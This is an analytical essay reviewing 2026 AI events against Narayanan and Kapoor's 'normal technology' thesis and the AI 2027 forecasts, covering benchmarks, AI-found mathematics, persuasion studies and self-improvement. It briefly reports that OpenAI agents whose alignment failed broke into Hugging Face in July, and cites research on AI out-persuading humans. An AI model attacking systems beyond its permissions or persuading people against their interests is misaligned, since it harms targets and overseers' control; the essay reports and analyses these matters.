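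Some of the best-documented uses of AI so far have been defensive. Ball (2026), in *The Silent Consensus*, describes a wave of disclosures, which some people call "Black October", of critical flaws that AI systems found in the internet's core infrastructure. Ball works at OpenAI but was giving his own views. The disclosures are part of an urgent effort to repair software worldwide, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor mean by resilience. The effort also creates a risk, because anyone who learns of a flaw before a hospital has installed the repair can use it to attack the hospital.

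In Tech Policy Press' *How the OpenAI Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI*, Justin Hendrix mentions that Hugging Face, an American company, turned to an open Chinese model to help fend off the July attack, before it knew that the attackers were agents of OpenAI, another American company. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that restricting open models can leave defenders worse off. It also suggests that a lead in the most advanced models, such as the US has, may give less protection than it seems to.

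On 25 September, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both governments evidently think AI could cause an international crisis, but the agreement doesn't show which is ahead. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 for a similar reason, and it didn't show how strong either side was.

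This record shows no shift of power on the scale of the nineteenth century's, but Britain's rise took about a century, so two years would be far too soon to see one.

### The predictions of November 2025

The joint statement in Asterisk contains several predictions that Narayanan and Kapoor share with the *AI 2027* team. How these predictions turn out can show whether both sides have misjudged the pace, but not which side is right.

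Both sides thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would match or beat expert humans on nearly all the benchmarks then in use, even ARC-AGI-3. This benchmark is a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored under 1 percent. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent under the foundation's standard conditions and 99.9 percent with memory-management features designed by OpenAI. AI is well on course to match or beat experts on nearly all these benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and perhaps earlier.

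But Narayanan and Kapoor said in the statement that high scores on these tests would not mean that AI could do the underlying work, and flaws since found in one of the best-known benchmarks support their view. OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, and found that at least 59.4 percent had faulty checks that rejected correct answers. Models had also seen some of the problems in training. The Decoder reported this in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

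They also agreed that AI might still fail at simple errands in 2029, such as booking a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. Nobody can check this yet, and it is hard to prove wrong because they said only that such failures would not surprise them much. The evidence from 2026 is consistent with it. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) that people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. Small error rates add up over long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will complete 30 steps without a mistake only about 74 percent of the time (0.99^30 ≈ 0.74).

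The third prediction looks the weakest. Both camps thought AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. By July 2026, according to Against Moloch's *AI Radar #35*, the OpenAI model behind the Hugging Face attack had disproved an important conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, including one on a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, October 2026).

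Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. Errors in the reasoning of these proofs are very unlikely, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper claims and that the result is new. OpenAI warns that results without Lean proofs may contain errors. If a specialist needed 40 hours for each paper, checking all 722 would take more than 14 working years. Checking proofs is now slower than finding them, as Narayanan and Kapoor's theory would predict, but AI's ability to find proofs improved much faster than they or their rivals expected.

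Whether this counts as independent science depends on how much people contributed and on whether mathematics is science. If even a few dozen of the new theorems hold up and the model found them without much guidance, both camps were too cautious about mathematics. The evidence from experimental science is less clear. In September Anthropic said its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026) that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

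AI has done worse at open-ended research. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report that they had leading agents attempt open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. Kapoor and his colleagues see a widening gap between tasks whose answers are easy to verify, where AI has improved rapidly, and tasks that require judgment about what is worth doing. The mathematical results fit that pattern, because proofs are among the most checkable kinds of intellectual work.

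Narayanan and Kapoor made another testable prediction without their rivals, which they repeated in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They expect that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and almost three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. Giving to charity may not be against the donor's interests, so the finding does not strictly contradict the prediction, but it makes the prediction less plausible than it was in 2025.

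### How the two camps have read the events

Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their framework but now state one condition more prominently. In September 2025, they put their doubts about self-improving AI in a footnote. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a conference of AI researchers that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for example through self-improvement. He added that he was not very worried about this possibility, because no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. He published the talk on 13 July 2026, before anyone outside Hugging Face had heard about the attack.

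In November, announcing a new research organization with Rishi Bommasani, he and Kapoor restated their position in four theses, none of which contains the word "normal". The first two largely repeat the original essay. The third is that institutions are a source of stability but need serious reform. The fourth is that alignment is only one of many defences, of which resilience is the most neglected. The July break-in arguably supports the fourth thesis, since the agents' alignment failed and other defences had to stop the damage. But several of those defences failed too, which may be a reason to question Kapoor and colleagues' confidence in them.

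The *AI 2027* team thinks that events since 2025 have mostly supported its view, but concedes that AI is speeding up AI research less than its scenario assumed. Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland say this is mainly because they overestimated the initial speed-up. Lifland expects plenty of evidence to distinguish between the two views before strong AGI arrives, but he worries that the evidence will need careful interpretation and that many people will not change their minds.

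Both sides now watch self-improvement more closely than anything else, and the first measurements appear to conflict. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. Kapoor and colleagues found that agents could not yet produce an acceptable research paper. Both findings could be accurate if much of AI research consists of experiments whose results are easy to check. The speed of self-improvement would then depend on how much of the remaining work needs human judgment, which neither finding measures.
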